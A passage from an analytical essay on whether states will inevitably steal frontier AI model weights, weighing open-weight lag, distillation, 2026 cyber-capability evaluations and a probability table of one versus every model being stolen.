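### Where half a year may be too short

The estimate is least reliable for models that speed up AI research. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights are worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that greatly accelerates research, because a lagging country could use it to get ahead. Agent-2 in *AI 2027* is such a model. A developer that tripled the speed of its algorithmic research for six months would do work that would otherwise have taken 18 months, and would keep the results after the model was out of date. DeepCent gains less from the theft because it is short of chips, and a real Chinese company might have the same problem.

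The lag could also grow. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that a four-month lag implied that a Chinese model should have matched Mythos Preview by then, but none seemed to have done so. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. Raschka's December figure of 93 days suggests that the gap has not widened in general, though he was not measuring hacking specifically.

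The lag may be short partly because of copying. If distillation has helped Chinese companies as much as American agencies believe, better defences against it would slow them down and make stolen weights useful for longer. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, other states, such as Russia or North Korea, would have to wait longer for a free substitute and would gain more from a theft.

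### Some model some day, or every model in time

"Inevitably" can mean either that states will eventually steal some frontier model or that they will steal every frontier model while it still matters. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every six months, or 20 in ten years, and each has the same independent chance of being stolen within its useful life.

| Chance of timely theft for each model | At least one of 20 stolen in time | All 20 stolen in time |
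|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Practically zero |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | About one in a million |
| 90% | Practically certain | 12% |
| 99% | Practically certain | 82% |

A modest risk is enough to make the first forecast likely, whereas the second is doubtful even if thieves succeed nine times in ten.

Real thefts would not be independent. A well-placed spy might take one model after another, which would make the second forecast more plausible than the table suggests. A state can also spend years getting into a company and then take whichever model is newest, which answers the objection that top-priority operations last for years while models go out of date in months. In *AI 2027*, however, the first theft leads to security measures that protect later models. Banerjee says that a thief may get only one chance, but that he would not be surprised if there were many, because security is hard.

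The evidence from 2026 gives the first forecast considerable support. Both OpenAI and Anthropic seem to fall well short of the LessWrong standard, and even a company that only just met it would have a 67 per cent chance of losing a model within ten years if the risk stayed the same and a state kept trying. A theft in the next few years could easily involve a model that still mattered. Such a theft is likely but not certain, and it depends on states wanting the weights enough.

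None of the evidence supports the second forecast, which would require states to succeed almost every time, within months of each model's completion, and to keep succeeding after companies had noticed the earlier thefts. Even *AI 2027*, which assumes weak security, a determined China and years of successful spying, has China steal Agent-2 but not the next two models.

The argument that companies may as well publish their weights because China will get them anyway holds only if something close to the second forecast is true. If China would otherwise have stolen one model in ten while it was still useful, publishing all ten would give it the other nine.
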